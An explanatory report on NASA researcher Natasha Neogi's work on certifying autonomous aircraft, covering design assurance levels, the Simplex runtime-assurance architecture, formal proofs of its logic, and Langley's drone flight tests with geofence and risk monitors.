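# Natasha Neogi on runtime assurance for autonomous aircraft

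## Why autonomous aircraft functions are hard to certify, and Neogi's work on the problem

Natasha Neogi is a research scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia. She studies how engineers can verify that the software flying an autonomous aircraft does what it should, and how regulators can come to certify it. Part of her work concerns runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in operation and intervening to keep it safe when its makers could not fully show its safety at design time. A trusted monitor checks the function that is hard to verify, and a trusted backup takes over when the aircraft nears an unsafe state. Neogi has written about when this arrangement, which she did not invent, deserves trust and how one might measure the risk it removes.

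She holds an M.Phil. in physics from Cambridge and a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and she worked in the Office of the Chief Scientist at NASA Headquarters before coming to Langley, according to the biography for her Texas seminar *Safety and Certification Issues in Learning-Enabled Systems* (2019). By 2021 she was a subproject manager of NASA's System-Wide Safety Project and a technical lead for the "assurance of responsible automation", according to *Natasha Neogi*, her speaker page at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. She was still at Langley in August 2026, when she was due to speak to one of the institute's committees on *NASA Aeronautics Safety Research and Development* (2026).

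Neogi's views appear in lecture slides, panels, conference and journal papers (nearly all co-authored), and NASA reports such as *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (2016), by Brat, Davies and colleagues. These views concern aviation assurance, not AI risk in general.

### What a certificate has to show

A new type of civil aircraft needs a type certificate before anyone may fly it. The manufacturer negotiates with the regulator (in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) which rules apply, and then demonstrates compliance with them, as Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. According to the slides of Neogi (2025), *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, the rules aim to ensure that items perform their intended, safe functions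 under any foreseeable operating condition, and that unintended functions are improbable. For software, the second aim is harder to meet than the first because it covers everything the item might do beyond its intended functions.

The vocabulary of risk matters here, because runtime assurance acts on one particular part of it. In 2022 Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, adopted the definitions of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that, together with worst-case surroundings, will lead to an accident. A drone that has left its approved airspace may be over an empty field and harm nobody. It is in a hazardous state all the same, because there could have been a crowd below. The risk from a hazard then depends on four things:

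- how bad the worst outcome would be (severity)
- how likely the hazard is to arise in flight
- how likely it is, once present, to end in an accident
- how long the exposure lasts

Designers eliminate, mitigate, control or accept each hazard they identify. They cannot eliminate every hazard, and the risk that remains when the system enters operation is called residual risk.

Severity also decides how much work a developer has to do. For simple systems, exhaustive testing and direct inspection can still find the design mistakes. For complex ones, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) concedes, exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Developers may then rely on a disciplined process of specifying, reviewing and verifying, with a rigour that rises with the severity of a malfunction.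 The design assurance level (DAL) expresses that rigour as a letter, with A the strictest. (The FAA says "development" assurance level.)

An older circular for small airplanes, the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), shows the mechanism plainly. For each class of airplane it gives the highest acceptable probability of a failure per flight hour and the usual level for the software and complex hardware of a primary system:

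| Severity of the failure | Light single-engine airplane | Commuter airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³, level D | 10⁻³, level D |
| Major | 10⁻⁴, level C | 10⁻⁵, level C |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁷, level B |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁶, level C | 10⁻⁹, level A |

If the failure of a flight-control program on a commuter airplane could cause multiple fatalities, its developers must normally work to level A. Level C is enough if a failure could at worst significantly reduce safety margins.

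The probabilities come from accident records. Light single-engine airplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility (10⁻⁴). Roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the airplane's own systems, which gives 10⁻⁵. The FAA assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per airplane and divided the figure equally among them, giving 10⁻⁶ each. Nobody can repeat this calculation for a new kind of autonomous aircraft, because it has no accident record.

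### Three barriers

Neogi and colleagues name three barriers to certifying increasingly autonomous systems, citing a 2014 National Research Council report. First, most traditional verification methods are insufficient, for instance because the software is too complex. Second, existing certification criteria do not address some of the systems' characteristics, such as potentially non-deterministic behaviour. Finally, safety standards focused on passengers and crew have to extend to third parties such as pedestrians.

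A NASA study that Neogi worked on found that protecting pedestrians changes most of the certification rules. *Expanding the Envelope of UAS Certification* (Maddalon, Hayhurst and colleagues, 2016) describes a mock set of certification requirements for a 1,000-pound uncrewed helicopter that sprays crops. The team went through the 260 existing regulations for ordinary small helicopters. They kept 11 as written, lightly edited 56, dropped 119, and folded the other 74 into three broader statements of intent. They also had to write four new sets of requirements for dangers that the helicopter rules did not cover: leaving the authorised area, hitting other aircraft, hitting obstacles on the ground, and losing the radio link to the pilot.

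The rules changed this much because the worst outcome is different for an uncrewed aircraft. Losing a conventional aircraft is catastrophic almost by definition, since there are people inside. An uncrewed helicopter may hurt nobody if it crashes in a field, but one that flies away in perfect working order could reach a town. Maddalon and colleagues therefore classified a complete loss of safety margins, such as a fly-away, as catastrophic in itself. Some of the rules they kept also had a different purpose. For example, a device that disengages a failed engine from the rotors protects the occupants of a normal helicopter, but on the sprayer it keeps broken rotor parts from striking bystanders. The analysis covered one aircraft over farmland, and the tally of rules would be different over a city.

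Existing rules also depend on the pilot. They require equipment to alert the crew to dangerous failures, and for large airplanes they require the equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let the crew intervene. Neogi and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that these requirements treat the aircraft as a tool used by a pilot who is responsible for its safety. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these events, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. An autonomous function that replaces the pilot also has to handle malfunctions that have no procedure, and nobody has written a requirement for that.

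DO-178C, the industry's guideline for airborne software, calls for developers to trace each requirement down to the code and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this is impossible for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from a training process and numerical weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. A network with frozen weights ordinarily returns the same output for the same input, so the paper is imprecise when it also calls such networks non-deterministic. However, the developer cannot work out from the requirements what the output will be for an input nobody has tried. A component that goes on learning in service adds a further problem, since its behaviour may come to differ from what the regulator examined. In June 2026 the European standards body EUROCAE was still developing ED-324, its dedicated standard for AI in aviation,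 with a target of December.

### Why a few tests are enough for a metal part

Conventional software is complex too, and civil aviation has an excellent record with it. In her 2025 slides, Neogi addresses what machine learning changes by comparing traditional physical components with machine-learning ones on the criteria they must meet, what testing can establish, and how far a good process guarantees a good product.

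The criteria for a physical part are simple and apply to the part as a whole, such as how often it breaks. It is hard to state precise, measurable criteria for a machine-learning component because it depends so heavily on its surroundings. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Neogi's Langley colleague Alwyn Goodloe notes that developers may have many gigabytes of bird photographs, but asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be. He calls a requirement "actionable" when engineers can refine it into a precise statement of what the system should do, and nobody knows how to write such a requirement for a bird classifier.

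Testing a physical part works because physical behaviour is continuous. Suppose a metal bracket holds at a load of 10 kilonewtons and again at 20. An engineer can infer that it would hold at 15, and at every other load in between, because nothing in the physics allows the metal to be strong at both ends and weak in the middle. Two tests have covered a whole range. A neural network that labels two similar images correctly gives no such warrant for the images between them. Some image classifiers change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Researchers do have a formal property that rules this out near a given input. In Goodloe's notation, a network N is locally robust at an input x₀ if

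∀x. ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

In words, every input within a distance δ of x₀ gets the same label as x₀. A proof of this restores some of the assurance that the bracket had without one. But the proof applies only around x₀, and it doesn't show that the label is correct.

Manufacturers of physical goods use statistical quality control. They sample bolts from a production line, infer from the sample how good the line is, and infer from that how good the untested bolts are. Software has no comparable batch to sample, because every copy of a program has the same faults. Neogi expects more rigorous development to produce better machine-learning components, but holds that this correlation cannot be the only evidence of their quality. This is awkward for certification, because a design assurance level largely requires a rigorous development process.

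Much of this comparison with metal also applies to ordinary software, which is hard to test by sample too. Neogi adapted it from a 2007 National Research Council report on dependable software in general, and a single "if" statement can make a conventional program behave quite differently on two neighbouring inputs. Conventional avionics can still be tested adequately because engineers can see where the program branches and trace each piece of code to a requirement. For the most critical software, DO-178C calls for tests that exercise every decision and every condition within it. Goodloe notes that testers can try to activate every neuron in a neural network, but that this is easy to achieve and means little. Machine learning differs from ordinary software in lacking actionable specifications and meaningful test coverage.

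Some learned components are easier to specify than others. Goodloe mentions ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft how to manoeuvre. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can write down what a learned version has to do. Perception is harder because the data set is the only specification available.

Other methods fill part of the gap. Neogi calls testing indispensable but doubts that anyone can say what "coverage" means for a machine-learning component. Simulation results reflect any errors in the underlying models and assumptions, and formal methods can provide proofs but often fail to scale. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic literature review that found that no single method suffices at all levels of criticality, and that formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some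 of the objectives.

### Proof before flight and checking during flight

Some of Neogi's own work used formal methods. In a 2019 seminar at the University of Texas at Austin, she described using Soar and Uppaal to verify an aircraft that learns. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for building software agents that reason and learn, and it stores an agent's knowledge as explicit if-then rules. Uppaal is a model checker, a program that searches the possible behaviours of a mathematical model for any that violate a stated property. The test case was a simplified urban flight in which the aircraft loses its control link over populated areas.

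*Assuring Intelligent Systems* (2021), a journal paper by Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues including Neogi, describes the steps. The team expressed the Soar agent's knowledge as logical rules and translated these into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. They proved the translation correct so that results about the automata would also hold for the agent. Uppaal could then check safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). For a lost link, a safety property might be that the aircraft never lands on a crowd, and a liveness property that it eventually lands. In the paper's example, the aircraft chooses among four contingency procedures while flying over a city.

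The method does not depend on how the agent learned its rules, but it cannot translate a neural network, which learns weights rather than rules. Bhattacharyya, Davis and Gupta (2021) continued to use urban air mobility as their case study in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* and thanked Neogi for her input on scenarios and verification.

Checking a safety property during flight requires much less than proving it beforehand. A model checker has to establish that the property holds for every trace the model can produce, where a trace is the record of states a system passes through as it runs. Runtime verification, as Neogi and colleagues describe it, checks only the trace the aircraft is actually producing. The monitor doesn't need a model of the neural network or an account of how it learned. If the property is that the aircraft stays inside a boundary, the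 monitor needs only position data. The method can also catch problems that designers didn't foresee, such as an unexpected interaction with another system or an untested mode, as long as the problem affects the property being monitored.

A proof can keep a faulty design from flying, whereas a monitor reports a violation, or at best predicts one, when the aircraft is already in the air. The monitor only produces an alert, so something else has to bring the aircraft back to a safe state. In the Simplex architecture, the common form of runtime assurance, a switch and a backup function do this.

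## How the monitor, the switch and the backup function bound an aircraft's behaviour

Engineers were guarding complex controllers with simple ones well before the current interest in machine learning. In their 2022 paper, Neogi and colleagues trace the Simplex architecture to "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha had already co-written a 1994 chapter on the underlying idea and a 1998 paper on using Simplex to upgrade control software safely while the system runs. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2024), which Sha co-wrote with Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, extends the architecture.

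### One control cycle

Neogi and her co-authors name four parts: a system under observation, a monitor, an assured mitigation function (the backup), and the decision logic that switches between them. Suppose that a neural network plans the route of a delivery drone, and that the drone has to stay inside its approved airspace. Several times a second, it goes through the same steps:

1. The route planner, which is the complex function, proposes a velocity.
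2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed and checks a stated property, for example that the drone still has room to stop before the boundary.
3. The backup function works out its own command, in this case to brake and hover.
4. The switch passes on the planner's command if the property holds, and the backup's command if it does not.

Nothing in this cycle depends on how the planner arrived at its velocity. Developers can therefore change the complex function without verifying the safety mechanism again, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on the method. This helps when the complex function is a neural network that developers keep retraining. According to the tutorial, however, runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, and developers still need some confidence in the complex function itself.

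The complex function can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Because he was unconscious, he could not respond to the cockpit warnings of "altitude" and then "pull up", or to his instructor shouting over the radio from another aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had installed less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

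The cockpit warning is comparable to runtime verification, and runtime assurance adds the automatic pull-up. Neogi and colleagues note that somebody still has to design an assured action that restores the violated property. An aircraft without a pilot may have nobody on board to act on an alert.

### Conditions on the monitor and the backup

According to the 2022 paper, runtime assurance is useful only if five conditions hold. The paper gives no examples, so the failures described here with each condition are this report's own illustrations.

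1. Engineers can clearly specify the safety property. A program can check "stay inside these coordinates". It cannot check "do not endanger anyone below" until someone defines danger, and with a bad definition the monitor will raise no alarm while the drone descends on a crowd.
2. The monitor is independent of the system it observes and interferes with it as little as possible. If both take their position from one satellite receiver, a single fault can send the drone over the boundary and hide the error from the monitor. A monitor that slows down the flight computer could cause a failure itself.
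3. Developers can demonstrate that the monitor checks the property correctly. A program that confuses feet with metres enforces the wrong boundary, however good the specification was.
4. Developers can assure the monitor and the surrounding architecture by conventional means, to the design assurance level that the safety property requires. Without this, the part that nobody can verify has only moved. A neural network that looks for people on the ground would need a monitor of its own.
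5. The monitor has a higher assurance level than the system it monitors. When two equally doubtful programs disagree, engineers have no good reason to let one overrule the other.

Neogi and her co-authors also require a backup action, and they want both it and the monitor to reach the "desired" level of the monitored function. This is probably the level the function should have, which can be higher than the level it achieves. For example, if a function should have level B but its developers can only support level D, the monitor and the backup must reach level B. That would explain how the monitor can meet the desired level and still satisfy the demand that it have a higher level than the function.

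Together, the monitor and the backup must guarantee either that the aircraft never leaves a safe state or that it always returns to one. Which guarantee is sufficient depends on the hazard. If a drone crosses an airspace boundary for two seconds and comes back, it briefly endangers the people below but probably doesn't harm them. A crash into the ground can't be reversed, so the monitor has to predict it.

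### How early the switch has to act

The guarantee holds only if control passes to the backup while it can still keep the aircraft safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but no brakes could stop it in time. If the monitor checks only whether the rule holds at that moment, the backup will take over too late to prevent the crash.

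The room that a backup needs is easy to calculate in a simple case. Imagine a drone that flies straight towards its boundary at speed v. A delay of t seconds passes between the moment when it should switch and the moment when it starts to slow down, which includes the time for sensing, computing and the response of the motors. The drone then brakes at a constant rate a. It stops in time if its distance d from the boundary at the start of the delay satisfies

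d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

The term vt is the distance flown during the delay, and v²/(2a) is the braking distance. At 10 m/s, with a total delay of 1 s and braking of 2 m/s², the drone covers 10 m before it slows and 25 m while it brakes, so it must switch at least 35 m from the boundary. Doubling the delay to 2 s raises this distance to 45 m. Doubling the speed to 20 m/s instead raises it to 120 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

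This calculation assumes that the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay, but an untrusted planner might change it. If the planner accelerates the drone at 2 m/s² throughout the one-second delay, the drone reaches 12 m/s and needs 47 m instead of 35 m. Engineers therefore have to allow for the worst command that the complex function could give, or enforce a trusted speed limit.

### False alarms and hazardous handovers

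A large margin prevents late switching, but a drone that gives up its route 100 m from the boundary, when 35 m would do, will interrupt many flights that were in no danger. Measurement error makes some early switching unavoidable. If the position reading can be off by 5 m in either direction, the drone has to switch when it appears to be 40 m away, and sometimes it will actually be 45 m away.

The developers of Auto GCAS took false alarms very seriously, and they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" in the system's requirements. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose all its protection. A 1995 study looked for an acceptable moment for the switch by having pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers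 concluded that a pilot should not regard a takeover as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up.

False alarms can be dangerous even on an autonomous drone, where there is no pilot for them to bother. For example, a backup that lands the drone immediately may put it down on a road it would otherwise have flown over safely.

The switch itself can also create a hazard, so Neogi and colleagues say that designers have to smooth the transition between the untrusted function's outputs and the backup's. Suppose the planner is tilting the drone forward to accelerate when the backup commands full braking. The abrupt change could unbalance the drone or swing the package hanging beneath it. Blending the two commands is gentler but postpones full braking, and the designer has to include the extra time in the delay t.

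A related problem arises when the aircraft stays near the limit. The backup pulls it back a little, and once the monitor's condition is met, the switch returns control to the complex function, which heads for the limit again. Hobbs and colleagues call this rapid alternation "chatter" and note that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other components. A common remedy is to latch the switch so that the backup keeps control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain. Its designers also blocked the manoeuvre during landings and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

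### What NASA's formal verification proves

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA Langley published a proof about the Simplex architecture in general. Neogi was not part of the team, but the System-Wide Safety Project, where she has been a subproject manager, funded the work. The team described the aircraft as a hybrid program, a mathematical model that combines continuous motion with discrete events such as switching. They checked the proof with PVS, a program that helps people construct proofs and accepts only valid steps.

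In their notation, α is the complex function, β is the backup, and S is the safety property. M is the condition that the monitor checks, and the complex function may keep control only while M holds. The monitor doesn't check continuously, but at least once every τ seconds. The statement to be proved is

[((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))*] S

where m(α) stands for the complex function running under the monitor. In words: the system repeatedly tests M, runs α under monitoring if M holds and β if it does not, and S is true however this unfolds. The engineers also choose a condition G, which describes the states in which the backup can safely take over. The team proved that the statement follows if three things are true:

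- The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either M or G holds.
- Whenever the complex function runs under the monitor from a safe state, the aircraft stays safe and ends in a state where M or G holds.
- From any state where G holds, the backup can run any number of times and the aircraft stays safe.

The middle requirement, that G must hold if M fails, is the recoverability condition again. It means that when the monitor detects a problem, the backup must still be able to fix it. Engineers have to prove all three requirements for their own aircraft, since the theorem does not establish them, but they can do this without modelling the inside of the complex function.

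Slagel and colleagues did this for three simplified drone operations. In one, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, as they might between tall buildings, and one of them moves sideways to let the other pass. They must always be more than a distance D apart, either along the line or across it. If neither flies faster than V and the sideways acceleration is A, the manoeuvre has to begin while they are still more than

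D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

apart. The square root is the time that the drone needs to move D metres sideways, and 2V is the fastest speed at which the gap can close. With invented values of 50 m for D, 10 m/s for V, 2 m/s² for A and one check per second, the distance comes to about 211 m. Each extra second between checks adds 20 m.

The other operations were following a leader and returning a fixed-wing aircraft to the middle of its airspace. The fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair, so it needs a warning zone around the area where the complex function may fly the aircraft. The zone must be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can cover between two checks, plus twice its largest turning radius. In the leader example, the team found while working on the proof that the interval between checks also needed an upper limit. That limit gives designers a sensor requirement based on the safety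 argument.

All three examples assume that the complex function respects a maximum speed, whatever else it does, so a real drone needs something trusted to enforce that limit. The fixed-wing example ignores height, and the equations of motion leave out wind and errors in measured position. In the model, the backup also flies its manoeuvre exactly as planned. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in an industrial system. Their proof is strong evidence that the logic of Simplex is sound, but weaker evidence about any actual aircraft, because its behaviour may differ from the model.

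They also verified a version in which the complex function can regain control. As before, safety holds on every run, but they proved only that at least one run of the backup returns to normal operation.

### When there is no safe default

The proof requires a backup that can run indefinitely without the aircraft becoming unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual candidates. A car or a drone with rotors can stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a clear area. But these options last only as long as the battery or fuel. An airplane that has lost its only engine can use neither, because it will come down within minutes.

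In her 2025 slides, Neogi lists the "lack of safe default mode/state" as an open question that may dominate the safety of a machine-learning component. She advises starting with learned functions in flight systems that have clear requirements, checkable outputs, and a means of correcting wrong outputs. This is sensible, but it leaves the harder functions for later. For example, if a learned function chooses where a failing aircraft should land, overruling it does not make the aircraft safe, because the aircraft still has to land somewhere.

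Neogi has also worked on a more ambitious approach, in which the aircraft works out a suitable fallback for its situation. *Intelligent Contingency Management for Urban Air Mobility*, a 2020 paper by Gregory, Campbell, Neogi and colleagues, proposed an architecture for passenger aircraft in cities. One component assesses what the aircraft can still do, another predicts its future state, and another decides whether to complete the mission or change it. Existing contingency management follows prescribed rules, and the team wanted a system that could also handle situations nobody had anticipated.

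In a presentation of the work, Gregory, Acheson and colleagues (2021) required that the aircraft keep flying if it is physically able to, and lose its abilities gradually. If a motor fails on an aircraft with many rotors, the system might redistribute the thrust, recalculate the range and pick a nearer destination instead of landing immediately. The safe default would then be whatever the aircraft can still do, and it would change during the flight.

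However, a backup like this is much more complicated than "brake and hover", and so much harder to assure. The proposal mixes conventional and learning algorithms, including deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for collision avoidance. If a learned component became the final backup, developers would have to assure it to the level desired for the function it replaces, as Neogi herself demands. The team seems to have been aware of this problem, since they were developing a trajectory planner without machine learning as an alternative and planned to introduce mature technologies first. They also reported formally verifying seven requirements for a rule-based agent, which covers a small part of such a system.

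The 2020 paper contains no test results, and in 2021 the simulation was still under development. Gregory (2025) still described "a small team" working in "a huge research field".

Research on emergency landings addresses a narrower problem. In 2021 Kim, Sharma, Atkins, Neogi, Dill and Young presented a conference paper on "assured contingency landing management". By March 2026 Ella Atkins was describing such a system, which can divert an aircraft to prepared or unprepared landing sites and replan around other traffic, according to UT Austin (2026), where she was giving a talk.

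Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, tested a planner on a simulated Cessna 182 without engine power near Washington, D.C. The planner searches for a gliding path to a landing site that avoids busy air corridors and densely populated areas. When it accounted only for the risk from other traffic, it took an average of 2.9 seconds on a laptop. An aircraft gliding at 40 m/s would cover about 116 m in that time. A safety guarantee would have to use the longest planning time, not the average, just as the drone near its boundary has to allow for its full delay.

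The planner assumes that the wind is steady and known, and that the aircraft can reach at least one landing site. If a site is reachable, the planner can supply a fallback for an aircraft that can neither hover nor circle. Otherwise, the aircraft has no safe state to switch to, and the most any backup can do is select the crash likely to hurt the fewest people.

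## NASA's drone tests and Neogi's measure of risk reduction

A small drone with rotors has easier fallbacks than a gliding Cessna, because it can land where it is, fly to a chosen site or hover. Engineers at Langley built a runtime assurance system around these manoeuvres, and Neogi and colleagues used it as the case study in their 2022 paper. The system's complex function is a commercial autopilot that runs ArduCopter, an open-source flight-control program. It is conventional software, but its assurance level is unknown.

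Neogi's colleagues did most of the engineering and testing. In *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance*, Moore, Young and colleagues (2024) thank her as a key contributor, but she is not an author of that report or of the other papers on the flights.

### Safeguard, the geofence monitor

The oldest part of the system is Safeguard, which monitors whether the drone stays inside its approved airspace and out of no-fly zones. Neogi co-wrote a 2016 requirements study that had proposed an independent onboard system of this kind. In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues describe the prototype as a Simplex architecture.

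Safeguard uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the hard boundary, which the operator loads before the flight. The terminate boundary lies ε short of the hard boundary, where ε is the farthest the drone could still travel if its motors stopped. The warning boundary lies ρε short of the hard boundary, where ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

The distances increase with the drone's speed. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 30 m takes about 2.5 s to hit the ground. In that time it travels about 5 m horizontally if it was flying at 2 m/s, and about 15 m at 6 m/s. With ρ set to 2, the warning would come 10 m from the boundary at 2 m/s and 30 m from it at 6 m/s.

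Safeguard has its own satellite receiver. Its developers used the PVS proof tool to verify the algorithms that detect boundary violations, and they built the software to NASA's Class B standard for mission-critical software on uncrewed spacecraft.

The prototype also had a backup that did not depend on the autopilot. Its terminate signal had a separate line to a mechanism that could, for example, release a parachute or cut power to the motors. In one flight test, the team simulated an autopilot failure. The drone ignored Safeguard's warning and continued towards a no-fly zone at 8 m/s. When it reached the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone never entered the zone. (The team often used a landing in place of a power cut to avoid wrecking the aircraft.)

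### From a sensor reading to a command

The later system added monitors for other hazards, such as a weak battery or a nearby building. Ancel, Young and colleagues, in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, explain how it combines them.

About once a second, a risk-assessment function estimates how likely the drone is to lose its navigation, its radio link or control of its flight. It uses a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of an event from the states of its possible causes. The function also predicts where the drone would fall after a loss of control and how likely it would be to injure or kill someone there. A table then converts the two probabilities into a recommended manoeuvre.

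At one point in a March 2022 flight, a simulated high wind put the probability of losing control at 0.10, and the probability of a casualty was 0.31, so the function recommended returning to the launch site. Further on, the simulated population was twice as dense, but the predicted impact point was on a building whose roof would shelter the people inside. The probability of a casualty fell to zero, and the function recommended no change. The team's experts estimated the loss-of-control probabilities, including the 0.10, by judgement rather than from measured failure rates, so these numbers are less exact than they look.

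The switch in this system is a function called Contingency Select and Trigger. It receives recommendations from the risk assessment and warnings from Safeguard, and when they conflict it follows a fixed order: land immediately, then land at an assigned site, then hover. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, give the thresholds for the flight tests, including these:

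| Condition | Manoeuvre | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated flight time left on the battery is under 200 s | Land immediately | 1 |
| Navigation reaches its failure level (6 satellites or 10 m of position uncertainty) | Land immediately | 1 |
| The pilot's radio link is lost | Land at an assigned site | 2 |
| An obstacle is less than 15.24 m (50 ft) away | Hover | 3 |

Safeguard's warnings get priority because Safeguard has the highest assurance level of these functions. According to Neogi and colleagues, an early warning makes the drone hover until the pilot decides what to do, and an urgent warning makes it land immediately.

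Before the switch sends a command, an autopilot monitor checks whether the autopilot can carry it out in its current state. Hovering, for instance, requires healthy navigation, while an immediate landing is always allowed. The switch also computes its own recommendation from the raw data and compares it with the one from the risk assessment. If they differ, it uses its own. This can catch a programming error in the risk assessment, but a faulty sensor could cause the same error in both functions.

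### Testing the software on the ground

Neogi and colleagues report that the team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. Of these, 472 were relevant failure cases, and 92 remained after the team removed duplicates. The engineers ran all 92 by editing logs from earlier flights, for example to lower the satellite count, and playing them back through the onboard software.

The 2022 paper by Ancel and colleagues shows that the 92 cases were configurations of the Bayesian network. The network has separate parts for navigation, the radio links, power and loss of control. These parts do not affect one another in the model, so the team saw no need to test every combination across them. The first run exposed a design error. The team fixed it and ran all the cases again, and the results were independently verified.

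This is a reasonable way to check that the network calculates what its designers intended, but not whether they chose the right probabilities and thresholds or whether real failures are as independent as the model assumes. For example, a single electrical fault might disable both navigation and radio. The team tested the switch separately, using simulated warnings from Safeguard's seven main categories and some of the network cases.

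### The flights

The flight tests used a drone with eight rotors that weighed about 13 kg. In the first phase, which had 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only logged the interventions it would have made. In the second phase, which had 54 flights and ended in October 2023, it sent its commands to the autopilot.

NASA's test range at Langley had no tall buildings or crowds to endanger, so the team added virtual ones to the system's maps. To keep the estimated probability of losing control at 0.1 or more without damaging the motors or the autopilot, they gave the system a simulated steady wind of 8 m/s. The recommendation would then change whenever the drone flew over a large enough virtual crowd.

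Flight F097 followed a triangular route, and the system intervened four times:

1. On the first side of the triangle, the drone passed over low buildings and some people without any intervention. It then came within 50 feet of a taller virtual building, and the system made it hover.
2. The pilot flew it past the building and reconnected the system. Within seconds the drone approached another building, and the system made it hover again.
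3. On the way to the top of the triangle, the drone approached a dense virtual crowd. The risk assessment recommended landing at an assigned site, while the obstacle monitor asked for a hover. The switch chose the landing, which had the higher priority.
4. About half a minute later, the drone was between two virtual buildings and over an even denser crowd. The switch chose an immediate landing over another hover, and the drone began to descend.

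After each intervention, the pilot disconnected the system with a relay, took control and put the drone back on its route. The pilot stopped the last descent within seconds, and the drone finished the route and landed as planned.

The flight shows that the switch could rank simultaneous hazards and that the autopilot followed its commands. It provides less evidence about whether the system intervenes early enough. In the fourth case, the system had already been recommending a landing while the pilot kept it disconnected, so the command went out as soon as the pilot closed the relay. The choice to land is also debatable. With real people below, the drone would have been descending into the crowd it was supposed to protect. A controlled descent is safer than a crash, but the drone had no fault, and flying on might have been safer still.

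In flight F115 the system intervened six times, once because of a low battery. The autopilot made a seventh intervention under its own failsafe rule, heading for a landing site after it detected a weak link to the ground station. Designers therefore have to consider how the safety rules inside a complex function interact with those of the runtime assurance system.

Ancel and colleagues report that the autopilot responded almost immediately and as expected "in almost all cases", and that they encountered no significant delays or errors. The flight notes in the report by Moore and colleagues record some unexpected behavior. On flight F098, for example, the pilot hovered over the last waypoint expecting the system to order a landing, but it never did. The notes don't include a reason.

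Moore and colleagues also verified only three kinds of hazard with active interventions in flight, and the others in simulation or in flights where the system only logged its decisions. None of the interventions in F097 or F115 came from Safeguard. Ancel and colleagues conclude that the virtual city gave good verification results but did not achieve full validation. In other words, the system largely did what its designers had specified, but the tests could not establish that the specification would keep people safe in a real city.

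### The untrusted autopilot flies the backup

Neogi's conditions for runtime assurance require a backup as trustworthy as the monitored function should be. In these flights, the system could interrupt the commercial autopilot's route, but it had to rely on the same autopilot to bring the drone to safety by hovering or landing.

This works if a functioning autopilot is following a dangerous route, but not if the autopilot can no longer control the aircraft. For example, the system treats ten seconds without the autopilot's regular "heartbeat" signal as an autopilot failure, which can lead it to recommend an immediate landing. But the landing command would go to the same autopilot that had stopped responding.

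Ancel and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that a full implementation would have an independent, highly assured controller for cases where the autopilot loses control of the aircraft. Safeguard's separate terminate line partly filled this role in the earlier prototype, but in the later tests an urgent Safeguard warning led to a landing command for the autopilot. Restoring the line would solve only part of the problem, because cutting the motors keeps a drone out of a no-fly zone but may drop it on someone inside the approved area.

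Some of the monitors met Neogi's conditions better than others. Safeguard came closest, with its own receiver and formally verified algorithms. The obstacle monitor was less independent because it took its position from the drone's navigation receiver. The risk assessment and the switch were developed only to NASA's less demanding Class C and classified as not safety-critical, even though the switch decides whether a Safeguard warning leads to a landing.

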